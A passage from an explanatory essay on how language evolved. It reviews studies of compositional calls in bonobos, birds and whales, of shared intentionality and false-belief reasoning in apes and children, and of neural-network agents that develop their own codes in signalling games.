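We also have to agree on what language is. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (Klinedinst, 2025) treats compositionality as the central property, meaning that the meaning of a whole expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The most direct test is whether someone understands a combination they have never encountered. A person who knows the words *bad* and *mopper* immediately understands *bad mopper*, and if someone invents the word *grimmer*, *bad grimmer*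 is just as clear.

Because human languages have a nested structure, speakers can always make new combinations, such as *grandmother* with one more *great* in front of it than a listener has ever heard. If an animal has only a few fixed calls, researchers may never have a new combination to test.

No animal has clearly passed a test like this with its own signals. Several have produced evidence of something similar.

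### Bonobos and chimpanzees

*Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) makes the strongest claim about our closest relatives. It distinguishes trivial compositionality, in which the meaning of a combination is the sum of its parts, from nontrivial compositionality, in which one part changes the meaning of the other. For example, *blond dancer* is trivial because the person is both blond and a dancer, while *bad dancer* is nontrivial because *bad* describes the dancing rather than the person.

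According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet spent five months recording bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She noted hundreds of details about what was happening around each call, such as what the caller did next and how others reacted. The team treated these details as a guide to meaning, much as linguists can infer a word's meaning from the words around it. They mapped every call so that calls used in similar circumstances lay close together, then checked where each two-call combination fell relative to its component calls.

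Berthet and colleagues identified four compositional combinations of bonobo calls, three of them nontrivial. For example, they interpreted a "peep" as roughly "I would like to" and a "whistle" as "let's stay together". Bonobos combined the two in socially sensitive situations. Because these were wild animals using their own calls, the result would mean the shared ancestors of humans and bonobos may already have combined meanings.

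Two criticisms make this conclusion doubtful. Klinedinst objects that the three nontrivial combinations do not follow a common rule. In English, *bad* changes the meaning of *dancer* and *singer* in the same way, which is why we think speakers apply a rule. If each combination of calls relates to its parts in its own way, bonobos could have learned each one as a separate signal.

The second criticism is statistical. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 735 calls recorded from 30 bonobos. Each of the 19 combinations occurred only 5 to 18 times. They replaced all the contextual details with random ones, so that no call had any meaning, and ran the original analysis 10,000 times. The analysis gave at least one significant result in 34.5% of the runs. When they left out the details that were missing from the original data, the figure rose to 84.3%.

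Making several comparisons could explain some of this, since eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false positive 34% of the time. But that can't easily explain the jump to 84.3%, which suggests that the pattern of missing details was creating apparent meanings.

Wartel and colleagues then shuffled the labels on the real calls and recalculated the map each time. In 26% of the shuffles, the separation between call types was at least as large as in the real data, so the original separation could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the data show no significant evidence of compositionality.

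This second test leaves the claim about bonobos unproven but doesn't refute it. The test covers single calls as well as combinations, and bonobos certainly use some single calls in particular situations, such as when they find food. If the test can't detect even those differences, the data are probably too sparse or the 336 contextual details too noisy.

Playback experiments avoid some of these problems because they measure how listeners respond. In *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, Clay and Zuberbühler (2011) trained four captive bonobos to find kiwi, which they preferred, in one place and apples in another. The researchers then played sequences of four calls that a familiar bonobo had made on finding one of the two foods. The listeners searched more in the place where they had learned to find that food. Single calls were poor guides to the food, so the listeners were probably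 using the mixture of calls. Combining information this way needs no grammar, because a sequence with more of the calls linked to preferred food can indicate better food whatever order the calls come in.

Chimpanzees that see a snake sometimes combine an "alarm-huu" with a "waa-bark", which they use to recruit others. The New York Times (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers played these calls to wild chimpanzees. Those that heard either call alone glanced towards it for a few seconds. Those that heard the pair paid attention for longer, and some jumped into a tree, as apes typically do when a snake is nearby. The simplest explanation is trivial compositionality, in which "danger" and "come here" together suggest a danger that requires others to come.

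### Japanese tits

Experiments on a small songbird, the Japanese tit, come closer to testing a new combination. The birds use an ABC call to alert others and a D call to attract them. Together, in that order, the calls bring other birds to gather around a predator and harass it. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues wanted to know whether the birds understood the combination or had learned it as a single signal. In 2017, they replaced D with *tää*, the recruitment call of the willow tit, a related species that shares their woods. Japanese tits responded to the new sequence much as they did to their own, but much less when the order was reversed.

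The design is clever because the birds should not have heard the artificial combination before. The first of Klinedinst's two alternative explanations is that ABC and D are separate messages from the same bird. A listener that hears "danger" and "come here" from one place may mob without any rule for combining them.

The second explanation is that the birds recognized the artificial call because it resembled a mobbing call. European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of North American chickadees they have never met, so tits may share an inherited sense of what such calls sound like. Suzuki and colleagues tested for resemblance by shortening *tää* to make it more like D, and the birds did not respond to the shortened call. But they reported this test only for *tää* played alone, not for the full combination. Klinedinst proposes repeating the experiment with Japanese tits that have never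 lived alongside willow tits. If these birds ignored the artificial call, that would be good evidence that the birds in the original experiment had learned *tää* and applied a rule to it.

If the tits do have a rule, it almost certainly evolved separately from ours, since the ancestors of birds and mammals split about 300 million years ago. That would be evidence that simple combination evolves without great luck. But the tits combine only two calls, so it would show nothing about nested sentences.

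### Whales

Whales are the most interesting candidates for a second origin of language in a lineage distant from ours, because some of them live in stable groups, have large brains and learn their sounds from one another. Sperm whales communicate with short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from about 60 whales in the eastern Caribbean and found that each one combines one of 18 rhythms with one of five tempos. Whales also sometimes add an extra click or gradually stretch the timing to match a partner. Combining these features lets them produce many more distinct codas than researchers had recognized. In 2025, Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that codas also differ in a way that resembles the difference between the vowels *a* and *i*.

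These features resemble the way human languages build many syllables from a few sounds, but they don't show that the codas have meanings that combine. Although some codas identify the group a whale belongs to, nobody has shown that an extra click or a different tempo tells another whale anything specific.

Humpback whales sing long songs that males learn from one another. In 2025, a team that included Inbal Arnon and Simon Kirby analysed eight years of songs recorded near New Caledonia. They divided the songs at points where the next sound was hard to predict from the one before, which is one way babies find the boundaries between words. The frequencies of the pieces followed the same distribution as those of human words, in which the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third.

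This distribution also describes the sizes of cities, so by itself it is weak evidence of language. The team did not claim that the pieces of song had meanings. Their result fits better with Kirby's theory of how learners shape languages, which may apply to whale song too. Whales seem to have evolved, independently of humans, the ability to learn and pass on complex sequences, which suggests that this ability was not the hard part of evolving language.

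### Whether any of it is language

Critics argue that even the most impressive animal calls belong to a different kind of system from human language. *Babbling Birds*, published in *Inference*, describes the calls of the southern pied babbler, another bird said to combine two calls, as a fixed and limited set that particular stimuli trigger involuntarily. It contrasts this with people, who can talk about anything at any time.

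That description fits apes less well. *An updated vocal repertoire of wild adult bonobos (Pan paniscus)* summarizes evidence that chimpanzees and bonobos call voluntarily and use the same call in different situations, and that populations differ in how they use calls and call combinations. But voluntary calls are not sentences, and on the evidence so far, the critics are right that no wild animal has a language.

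Mills and colleagues, by contrast, note that a comparison of many species found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks precursors in other animals. On that view, humans differ from other animals only in degree. But a difference of degree can be very hard to evolve. For example, two-call combinations may be common, while the change that lets a speaker keep combining them may have happened only once.

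Learning sequences of sounds has evolved outside our lineage, and combining two signals probably has too, so neither is likely to have been the hard step. The ability to make open-ended combinations of signals and the willingness to use them to tell others things remain candidates, because only humans are known to have either.

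## Shared intentions and mind-reading as the hard part behind language

Linguists have paid most attention to the first of these two abilities, making open-ended combinations. Some psychologists think the second, the willingness to tell others things, was harder to evolve. They argue that rules for building sentences are useless to creatures that don't want to inform one another or can't work out what others mean. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has done the most to develop this view. *Social interaction, languaging and the operational conditions for the emergence of observing* quotes him as saying that the linguistic code "rests on a nonlinguistic infrastructure" of understanding intentions and sharing background knowledge.

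### What a pointing finger means

*Why Don't Apes Point?* (Tomasello, 2006) illustrates how the meaning of a gesture depends on shared background. If a stranger on the street points at the side of a building, you will have no idea what he means. If you both know that you are looking for your dentist's new office, he means that the office is there. If you are both looking for shelter from the rain, he is suggesting that you go inside.

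The background has to be shared, meaning that each of you knows it and knows that the other knows it. If you are looking for the dentist but the stranger has no way of knowing that, you would not take his gesture as directions, even if he happened to point at the right door. Researchers call this shared background common ground, and spoken sentences depend on it too. *It's cold in here* can be a complaint, a request to close the window or praise for a wine cellar.

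### Communication as showing and reading intentions

In 1986, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson argued that a signal is only evidence of what the speaker means, and the listener has to infer the rest. Older theories treated communication as a code, in which a speaker turns a thought into a signal and a listener turns the signal back into the thought. Sperber and Wilson also distinguished two intentions. Someone who yawns theatrically while looking at her host wants him to realize that she is tired, which is her informative intention. She also wants him to notice that she is trying to tell him so, which is her communicative intention. The host looks for an interpretation that makes the display worth his attention, such as that she would like to go home. An ordinary yawn may also reveal that she is tired, but without either intention.

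The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips applied this theory to evolution. He argues that most animal signals work as codes, while human communication began with people openly showing that they meant something and others inferring what they meant. Words came later, as conventions that made this communication more precise. On his account, a speaker intends a listener to believe that the speaker intends the listener to believe something. Keeping track of these nested states takes a sophisticated theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others.

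Tomasello puts more weight on cooperation. His central idea is shared intentionality, the ability and motivation to form joint goals and joint attention with others, each knowing that the other shares them. Two people who happen to be walking to the same place don't have a joint goal unless they are walking together. *Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) similarly defines joint attention as two people attending to the same thing while both are aware that they are attending to it together. The third element is a set of motives for communicating, which are to request things, to inform others of things that would help them, and simply to share an experience.

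Stephen Levinson calls the social abilities behind language the "interaction engine". *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* lists its critical ingredients as attributing intentions to others, common ground, and wanting others to recognize one's own intentions. In *The interaction engine*, Levinson (2022) argues that languages differ so deeply in structure that people are unlikely to inherit a single template for grammar. In his view, infants instead inherit the ability and motivation to learn whatever system surrounds them, and he thinks this has recognizable precursors in other primates.

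All these accounts involve understanding other minds, but theory of mind and shared intentionality differ. A con artist needs an excellent theory of mind but has no joint goal with the victim. Because experiments had shown that some other primates understand a good deal about what others see and want, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), moved away from the idea that understanding intentions was the crucial human ability. If Tomasello is right, an ape could be good at predicting others and still have no reason to talk to them.

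### Apes and children on the same tasks

In the basic experiment, one person hides food or a toy in one of three containers, and a second person, whom the subject already knows as a helper, points to the right one. Two-year-old children did very well in the version that Tomasello describes, and later work found that 14-month-old infants also understood the gesture. The apes as a group did no better than chance, although they paid attention on nearly every trial.

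Apes easily follow the direction of a gaze, so seeing where the finger pointed was not their difficulty. In a 2004 variation by Brian Hare and Tomasello, the experimenter first competed with the ape for food, then reached in vain towards the right container through a hole that was too small. The outstretched arm looked much like pointing, but this time the apes chose correctly. Tomasello and Carpenter interpret this to mean that apes understand when someone wants to get into a container, but not when someone is trying to help them by telling them about it.

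Children also point to help others before they can talk. In one study, an adult stapled papers in front of 12-month-olds, and someone moved the stapler while the adult was distracted. When the adult came back and looked around for it, the infants often pointed to the stapler, though they had nothing to gain. In 2006, Tomasello wrote that nobody had reliably observed one ape pointing for another.

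Joint goals show a similar contrast. Felix Warneken and colleagues gave collaborative tasks to children of 18 and 24 months and to three young chimpanzees raised by humans. When the adult partner stopped partway through, children at both ages tried to get the adult to rejoin, while the chimpanzees never did and mostly tried to finish the task alone.

In the largest comparison, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees both solved about 68% of the problems about space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as following a pointing gesture or learning from a demonstration, the children solved about 74% and the apes roughly half that. This is good evidence that two-year-olds are not simply more intelligent than apes all round.

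These comparisons are not entirely fair to the apes. The experimenters were humans, so only the children dealt with their own species. The children had also grown up in families where people often point, and upbringing seems to matter. Dogs, which live with people, follow pointing gestures well, so following them cannot require full shared intentionality. Some of the claims about apes were also too absolute. In 2022, Claudia Wilke and colleagues described a wild chimpanzee in Uganda that held out a leaf to her mother, apparently just to show it to her. One observation does not show that apes match humans, but it suggests that they may have a weak motive to share rather than none.

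### False beliefs in apes and infants

The standard test of theory of mind asks whether someone can recognize that another person holds a false belief. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children usually answer correctly from about the age of four, and researchers now give language models similar stories. Apes can't answer questions, so experimenters infer what the apes expect from their behavior.

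Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tracked the eye movements of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched short films in which a man fought with someone in a King Kong costume. In the first film, King Kong hid in one of two haystacks while the man watched. King Kong then moved again, which the man saw in one version and missed in the other, and left altogether while the man was away. The man came back and walked towards a point between the haystacks, and the researchers recorded which haystack the apes looked at first. In the second film, the man was looking for a stone in one of two boxes.

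| Film | Apes tested | Looked at either place | Looked first where the man wrongly believed the object was | Chance of so uneven a result from random looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Kong in a haystack | 40 | 30 | 20 | 9.8% |
| Stone in a box | 30 | 22 | 17 | 1.6% |

The first result alone is weak. Combining the results from the 29 apes that saw both films gives much stronger evidence that they were not looking at random, but it doesn't show what they were thinking. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that an ape could succeed by applying the rule that people search where they last saw something, without any idea of belief. Cecilia Heyes proposed a still simpler explanation based on ordinary processes of attention and memory. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, tested her explanation by replacing the characters with inanimate objects,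 and the results did not support it. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, reported that apes also made this distinction when helping a person.

The ape experiment copied the design of a well-known 2007 study of two-year-olds, in which most of the 20 infants analysed looked towards the place where an actor falsely believed a ball to be. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce this result. It tested 160 two-year-olds with the original films, and two of the original researchers took part. After exclusions, 22 of 49 infants looked at the correct side first, about what guessing would produce. Only 49 of 90 infants had looked to the correct side in an earlier trial without a false belief, so the films may not get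 infants to predict actions at all.

*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) had already reported failures to repeat the result with groups of 48 and 78 young children. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tried four measures on 66 two-year-olds, and neither the looking test nor an interaction-based test replicated. A collaboration between many laboratories then asked the easier question of whether people's eye movements distinguish an actor who knows where something is from one who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reported that the eye movements of 703 adults did, but those of 521 toddlers did not.

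These failures don't show that infants lack a theory of mind, since the method may be at fault. But the ape result seemed easy to interpret because human infants had passed the same test, and that comparison no longer holds. The ape result also needs an independent replication. For now, it is reasonable to think that apes can predict where a mistaken person will search, but it is unclear whether they understand why.

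### Bonobos that point for an ignorant partner

Communicating with others is different from predicting them. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested whether apes adjust their signals to what a listener knows. The study involved three male bonobos, including Kanzi, who was famous for learning to communicate with symbols. Each bonobo sat opposite a human partner and watched someone else hide food under one of three cups. In 24 trials, the partner saw the hiding through a window, and in another 24 an opaque barrier blocked the view. The partner then waited ten seconds while wondering aloud where the food was. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

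The odds of a bonobo pointing at the cups were about three and a half times as high when its partner had not seen the food being hidden, and the bonobos also pointed sooner. They usually pointed to the right cup. In a control experiment, one bonobo pointed more when an ignorant partner was there than when the seat was empty, so he was not just reaching for the food.

The result fits an earlier finding by Catherine Crockford and colleagues that wild chimpanzees call more about a snake when their companions have not seen it. Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect and that she would like to see more animals tested.

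Critics offered two other explanations. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, argues that the bonobos may have learned when pointing helps them get food. During training, the partner always saw where the food was and always handed it over, so the bonobos learned that they didn't need to point. The trials with a window looked almost identical to training, but with the opaque barrier, a bonobo that did nothing would get food only about a third of the time. In Tauzin's own experiments, which gave the subjects no practice, both apes and human infants could adjust how they pointed, but only the infants did so to inform a partner who lacked information.

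Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key outside the window. When a stranger walks by, the prisoner bangs on the window and points, despite having no idea what the stranger knows. A bonobo might likewise point because it has no expectation about what its partner will do, without understanding that he is ignorant. A better test would be whether bonobos are surprised when an ignorant person immediately picks the right hiding place out of fifty. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, concede that their experiment alone can't rule out this explanation of the pointing, though they think the wider evidence favours their interpretation.

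Even on the most generous reading, these findings are compatible with Tomasello's main claim. The bonobos pointed to get food, so their gestures were requests. The observations of wild chimpanzees challenge the claim more, because a warning about a snake helps the listener. But a chimpanzee may call more often just because the others are behaving as if there were no snake. The evidence that apes have some theory of mind is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have a motive to inform.

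### Does language depend on mind-reading or teach it?

Two lines of work question whether sophisticated mind-reading could have come before language. The philosopher Richard Moore argues that Sperber, Wilson and Scott-Phillips overcomplicate communicative intentions. In his view, an individual communicates intentionally if it signals to get a response and makes clear whom the signal is for, perhaps by catching the other's eye. Neither requires nested beliefs about beliefs. Apes that wait until another is looking before they gesture may meet both conditions. If so, this kind of communication is older than humans and cannot be the hard step.

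Heyes questions whether mind-reading is genetically inherited. In 2014, she and Chris Frith compared it to reading print, which people learn from others and which the brain did not evolve to do. They argued that children learn to think about beliefs and desires because adults talk to them about these things. If so, adults' mind-reading is partly a product of language, and its absence in other animals is weak evidence about the genetic changes that made language possible.

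Deaf children born to hearing parents provide the best test, because many have normal social lives but little access to language in their early years. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that the more these children's language is delayed, the later they begin to understand false beliefs, even on tests that use almost no words. Both their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences such as *Sally thinks the marble is in the basket* predict success. That sentence can be true even if the marble is not in the basket, so sentences like it may give children a way to represent a false belief.

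Brain scans provide similar evidence. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* studied 33 children who used American Sign Language, 12 of whom had first encountered it up to seven years late. In the late learners, a brain region that usually specializes in thinking about other minds responded less selectively than in native signers of the same age, and more like the same region in younger children. All 33 children were fluent when they were scanned, so language delay may have lasting effects.

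Adults who have never learned an established language are a more extreme case. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* found that deaf adults in Nicaragua who used only homesign could work out what another person sees and understood that a photograph can be out of date, but had trouble with false beliefs despite a lifetime of watching other people. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language did worse on false-belief tests than younger signers, whose language was richer. The first signers improved over the next two years, after they had learned more words for mental states.

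Not every study finds this link. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their theory of mind. The study's tests were harder and probably in writing, which may have hidden a real effect.

Together, the studies are good evidence that language helps people reason explicitly about false beliefs. This is a problem for Scott-Phillips if communication requires the same kind of reasoning, because then neither could have come first. But homesigners show that communication doesn't require it, since they communicate with their families and combine gestures in a consistent order. Hearing infants also point to inform others years before they can pass the test about Sally. Language seems to need people who share attention, want to inform others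 and roughly track what others have seen. More elaborate mind-reading could then have developed alongside language, each improving the other.

### If the improbable step was cooperation

If this is right, the hard step may have been a change in how our ancestors cooperated, with language following easily. A motive to inform might be rare because an animal that tells others about a fruit tree gets less fruit, and listeners do better to ignore information they can't trust. Natural selection favours informing others only if speakers and listeners have enough interests in common, for example because they are relatives or depend on each other for food.

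*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* argues that the success humans have gained from cooperation and shared knowledge can't explain the change, because natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees were alike when they separated, so a good explanation has to identify something that favoured cooperation in one lineage and not the other.

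Shared childcare is one possible origin of human mind-reading and shared intentions. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that when several adults help raise infants, the infants who survive are those good at engaging adults other than their mothers. Levinson suggests that the tender, attentive way mothers interact with infants spread to relations between adults through a process he calls cuteness selection. He compares it to runaway sexual selection, in which a trait and a preference for it reinforce each other, as may have happened with the peacock's tail.

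Neither proposal makes the change obviously improbable. Shared childcare has evolved several times, including in marmosets, small South American monkeys. *Hallmarks of social action in the vocal turn-taking of wild common marmosets* concerns one social skill they share with us, taking turns when they call. But marmosets have not evolved language, so shared childcare is not enough. If it leads to language only in apes with large brains, then the rare event was the combination, and nobody knows how often apes would have evolved shared childcare.

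The second half of the claim, that language follows easily, is also hard to test. The Nicaraguan signers produced a new language within a few decades, but they may have inherited abilities for grammar as well as the motive to share. Kanzi, by contrast, learned many symbols from people, but he used them mostly to ask for things and never mastered nested sentences. No known animal has the human motive to inform without human grammar, or the reverse, so we can't tell which would have produced the other.

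This view does change the kind of accident that language required. Tomasello and Carpenter call shared intentionality a small psychological difference with huge effects. A small change in motivation may need few mutations, and useful mutations of that kind might arise often. The improbable part would then be the circumstances in which natural selection favors giving others useful information. The wait for those circumstances would depend little on mutation rates and mostly on how often an intelligent, social species adopts a way of life in which its members need each other to survive. Since the timing model leaves room for only one hard step in the human lineage, if shared intentionality was that step, grammar must have been easy or part of the same step.

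## Can learning agents invent a language from scratch?

Nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether grammar follows once cooperation is in place, but programmers can run a smaller test. They build artificial agents that share a goal but have no language, and see whether the agents create one. Researchers call signalling systems learned this way emergent communication. The agents are usually small neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random and change during training. A language model learns from text that people wrote, but these agents see none, so they have to create their own code, as our ancestors did.

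The agents are only partly like our ancestors. The programmer gives them an ability to learn, a channel for signals and a shared reward. If the hard part of human evolution was shared intentionality, or anything else that makes animals willing to inform each other, these experiments skip it and test only whether willing partners arrive at a language.

### The signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a game that shows how signals can acquire meanings without prior agreement. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as whether it is raining. The sender chooses one of two signals, the receiver decides whether to take an umbrella, and both gain if the decision suits the weather. Either signal can mean rain, as long as both players treat it that way. But the sender could also signal at random while the receiver ignores the signals. Neither can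 do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver learns nothing from random signals and the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores them. So the game doesn't guarantee that a code will arise.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two neural networks play a version of this game with photographs. It is a referential game, in which one agent has to pick out an object for another. A round goes as follows:

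1. The program picks two of 463 kinds of object at random, such as a cat and a car, and a photograph of each. It makes one of them the target.
2. The sender gets both photographs, with the target marked, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The symbols mean nothing at the start.
3. The receiver gets the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and chooses one.
4. If the receiver chose the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

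A rule called REINFORCE then adjusts the weights of both agents:

change in weights = step size × reward × ∇ log p.

Here p is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. Suppose a simple sender has two symbols and is equally likely to use either for a cat. It sends symbol 1, and the receiver picks the cat. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of sending symbol 1 for a cat rises from 50% to 52.5%. If the receiver had picked the car, the reward would have been 0 and the probability would have stayed at 50%.

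At first the receiver is right about half the time, by luck. But random weights are never perfectly balanced. The sender may use symbol 1 slightly more often for cats, and the receiver may choose cats slightly more often when it gets symbol 1. This pairing then wins a little more than half its rounds, and the rule strengthens both tendencies.

After training, the agents won at least 99% of their test rounds. One type of sender did so with only two symbols, which seemed to separate living things from non-living ones. That distinction can't fully explain their success, since the agents also won when both photographs showed animals. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch with a generic visual processor* reports that, in a later test of the same networks, the trained agents could also communicate about patches of random noise. Their symbols therefore referred at least partly to simple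 visual features, and not to kinds of object as words do. For example, a symbol that meant something like "the brighter one" would win many rounds.

Lazaridou and colleagues made the agents' code easier for people to understand by also training the sender to name 100 kinds of object from human labels. People shown the sender's word and a new pair of pictures chose the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sender used *dolphin* for a stretch of sea, for example. The labels supplied these meanings, so the agents no longer had to invent them.

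Other early results looked more like language. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, reported that groups of agents in a simulated world developed strings of symbols with a vocabulary and a simple syntax. When the agents had no channel for symbols, they pointed and guided one another. These agents, which shared a reward, readily learned to point to inform others, which apes rarely if ever do.

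### Why structured codes don't appear by default

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues argued that such structure appears only when researchers restrict how the agents communicate. Their game had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent saw an object, and a questioning agent that couldn't see it had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, in two exchanges of one symbol each. The researchers kept a fifth of the objects out of training to test whether the agents could describe new combinations of attributes.

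| Setting | Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Both attributes right, objects seen in training | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabularies | 64 | 64 | 100% | 25.6% |
| Enough symbols to name each attribute and value | 3 | 12 | 100% | 38.5% |
| Few symbols, and no memory for the answering agent | 3 | 4 | 100% | 74.4% |

Random guessing would get both attributes right about 6% of the time. With large vocabularies, the answering agent ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, a code that doesn't cover objects absent from training. With 12 answer symbols, the meaning of an answer depended on the question and on whether the answer came in the first or second exchange.

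In the last setting, the answering agent couldn't tell which exchange it was in, so each symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The agents then developed a code that was compositional, like human languages. They used one question symbol to ask for colour and another to ask for shape, and the answer 1 always meant blue if the question was about colour.

Counting the possible codes shows why restrictions matter. Suppose there are 16 objects, with four colours and four shapes, and 16 possible messages of two symbols each. There are about 21 trillion ways to give each object its own message. Only 1,152 of these codes, or one in 18 billion, are compositional, meaning that one position stands for colour and the other for shape. All of the codes earn the same reward on objects the agents have practised with, so something other than the reward has to favour the compositional ones. Learning doesn't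 choose among codes at random, so one in 18 billion isn't the probability of getting a compositional code.

### Measuring structure

Researchers usually measure how compositional a code is by its topographic similarity. This is the correlation, over all pairs of meanings, between how different the meanings are and how different their messages are. A high value means that similar meanings have similar messages. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) attributes the measure to Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby.

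Two-letter messages can name four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. In a regular code, their names are AA, AB, BA and BB, in that order, so the first letter gives the colour and the second the shape. In a scrambled code, their names are AA, BB, BA and AB. The distance between two objects is the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between two messages is the fewest single-letter edits that turn one into the other.

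| Pair | Difference in meaning | Difference in message, regular code | Difference in message, scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the regular code, the two columns match exactly, so the topographic similarity is 1. For the scrambled code, we subtract the average of 4/3 from every entry, multiply the deviations pair by pair and add them up, which gives −2/3. The squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3)/(4/3), or −0.5. (Researchers normally correlate ranks instead of the numbers themselves, but with only two different values in each column the result is the same.)

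Topographic similarity is an imperfect measure. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) constructed a small language in which every position refers to just one attribute. The language scores only 0.82, because two of its three positions refer to the same attribute. Photographs pose a bigger problem because they don't come with a list of attributes, and researchers have to choose how to compare them. *Emergent Communication* (2022), a study of overfitting in Lewis games, found that topographic similarity didn't track how well agents described new photographs.

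### Generalizing without structure

Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) also questioned whether agents need a compositional code to talk about new things. In their game, a sender described an object and a receiver had to reconstruct it. Objects had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and training left out a tenth of the combinations.

When the objects had two attributes with 10 values each, the agents got every new combination wrong. With 100 values each, they got almost all of them right. The larger number of training examples doesn't fully explain the difference. In a further test, the researchers always drew 10,000 objects but varied how many were possible. The agents got 92.7% of new combinations right when there were 10,000 possible objects, but 22.8% when there were 40,000. Agents learn to combine values when they see each one alongside many others. So Kottur and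 colleagues' agents may have done badly on new objects partly because their world had only 64 objects.

The codes that worked for new objects were mostly not compositional. Among 141 versions of the game, only four showed a significant correlation between success on new combinations and any of three measures of structure. In one version, codes that got more than 98% of new combinations right ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) compares experiments with people and with neural agents, and reports that people seem to differ in this respect. The need to describe new things is therefore not enough to explain why human languages are compositional.

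Chaabouni and colleagues kept a trained sender fixed, taught its code to new receivers, and found that they learned a code faster the more compositional it was. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was as high as 0.87 for receivers of the same design as the original and about 0.35 for receivers of a quite different design. The researchers suggest that compositional structure may first arise by chance, like a mutation, and then spread because new learners pick it up easily.

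### Codes that waste effort

Human languages also save effort. In every language linguists have examined, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents would develop the same pattern. The sender had 1,000 things to name, with the most common appearing 1,000 times as often as the rarest, and could use messages of up to 30 symbols.

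The agents gave the longest messages to the most frequent things, the opposite of what people do. The table shows the average message length, with common messages weighted more heavily than rare ones.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code with 40 symbols | 2.3 |
| Arabic, 1,000 most frequent words | 3.1 |
| English, 1,000 most frequent words | 3.7 |
| Agents that pay a penalty for length | 7.2 |
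| Random typing on 40 keys | 21.3 |
| Agents with no penalty | 29.4 |

The receiver could tell long messages apart more easily, even before training, and the sender faced no penalty for sending them. With a small penalty for each symbol, the agents gave short names to frequent things, though their code remained less efficient than English. People behave similarly. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment by Jasmeen Kanwal and others in which people preferred longer words when these took no extra effort.

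*LazImpa* (2020) imposed pressures closer to those of conversation by penalizing the speaker for long messages and making the listener guess the meaning as early as it could. Together these produced an efficient code. A review of such work, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), reports that patterns of human language missing from the early simulations appeared when researchers added human-like limits. This is good evidence that the inefficient codes resulted from the design of the games. It is weaker evidence about how human languages arose, because the researchers knew which patterns they hoped to recover.

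### Learners who change the language

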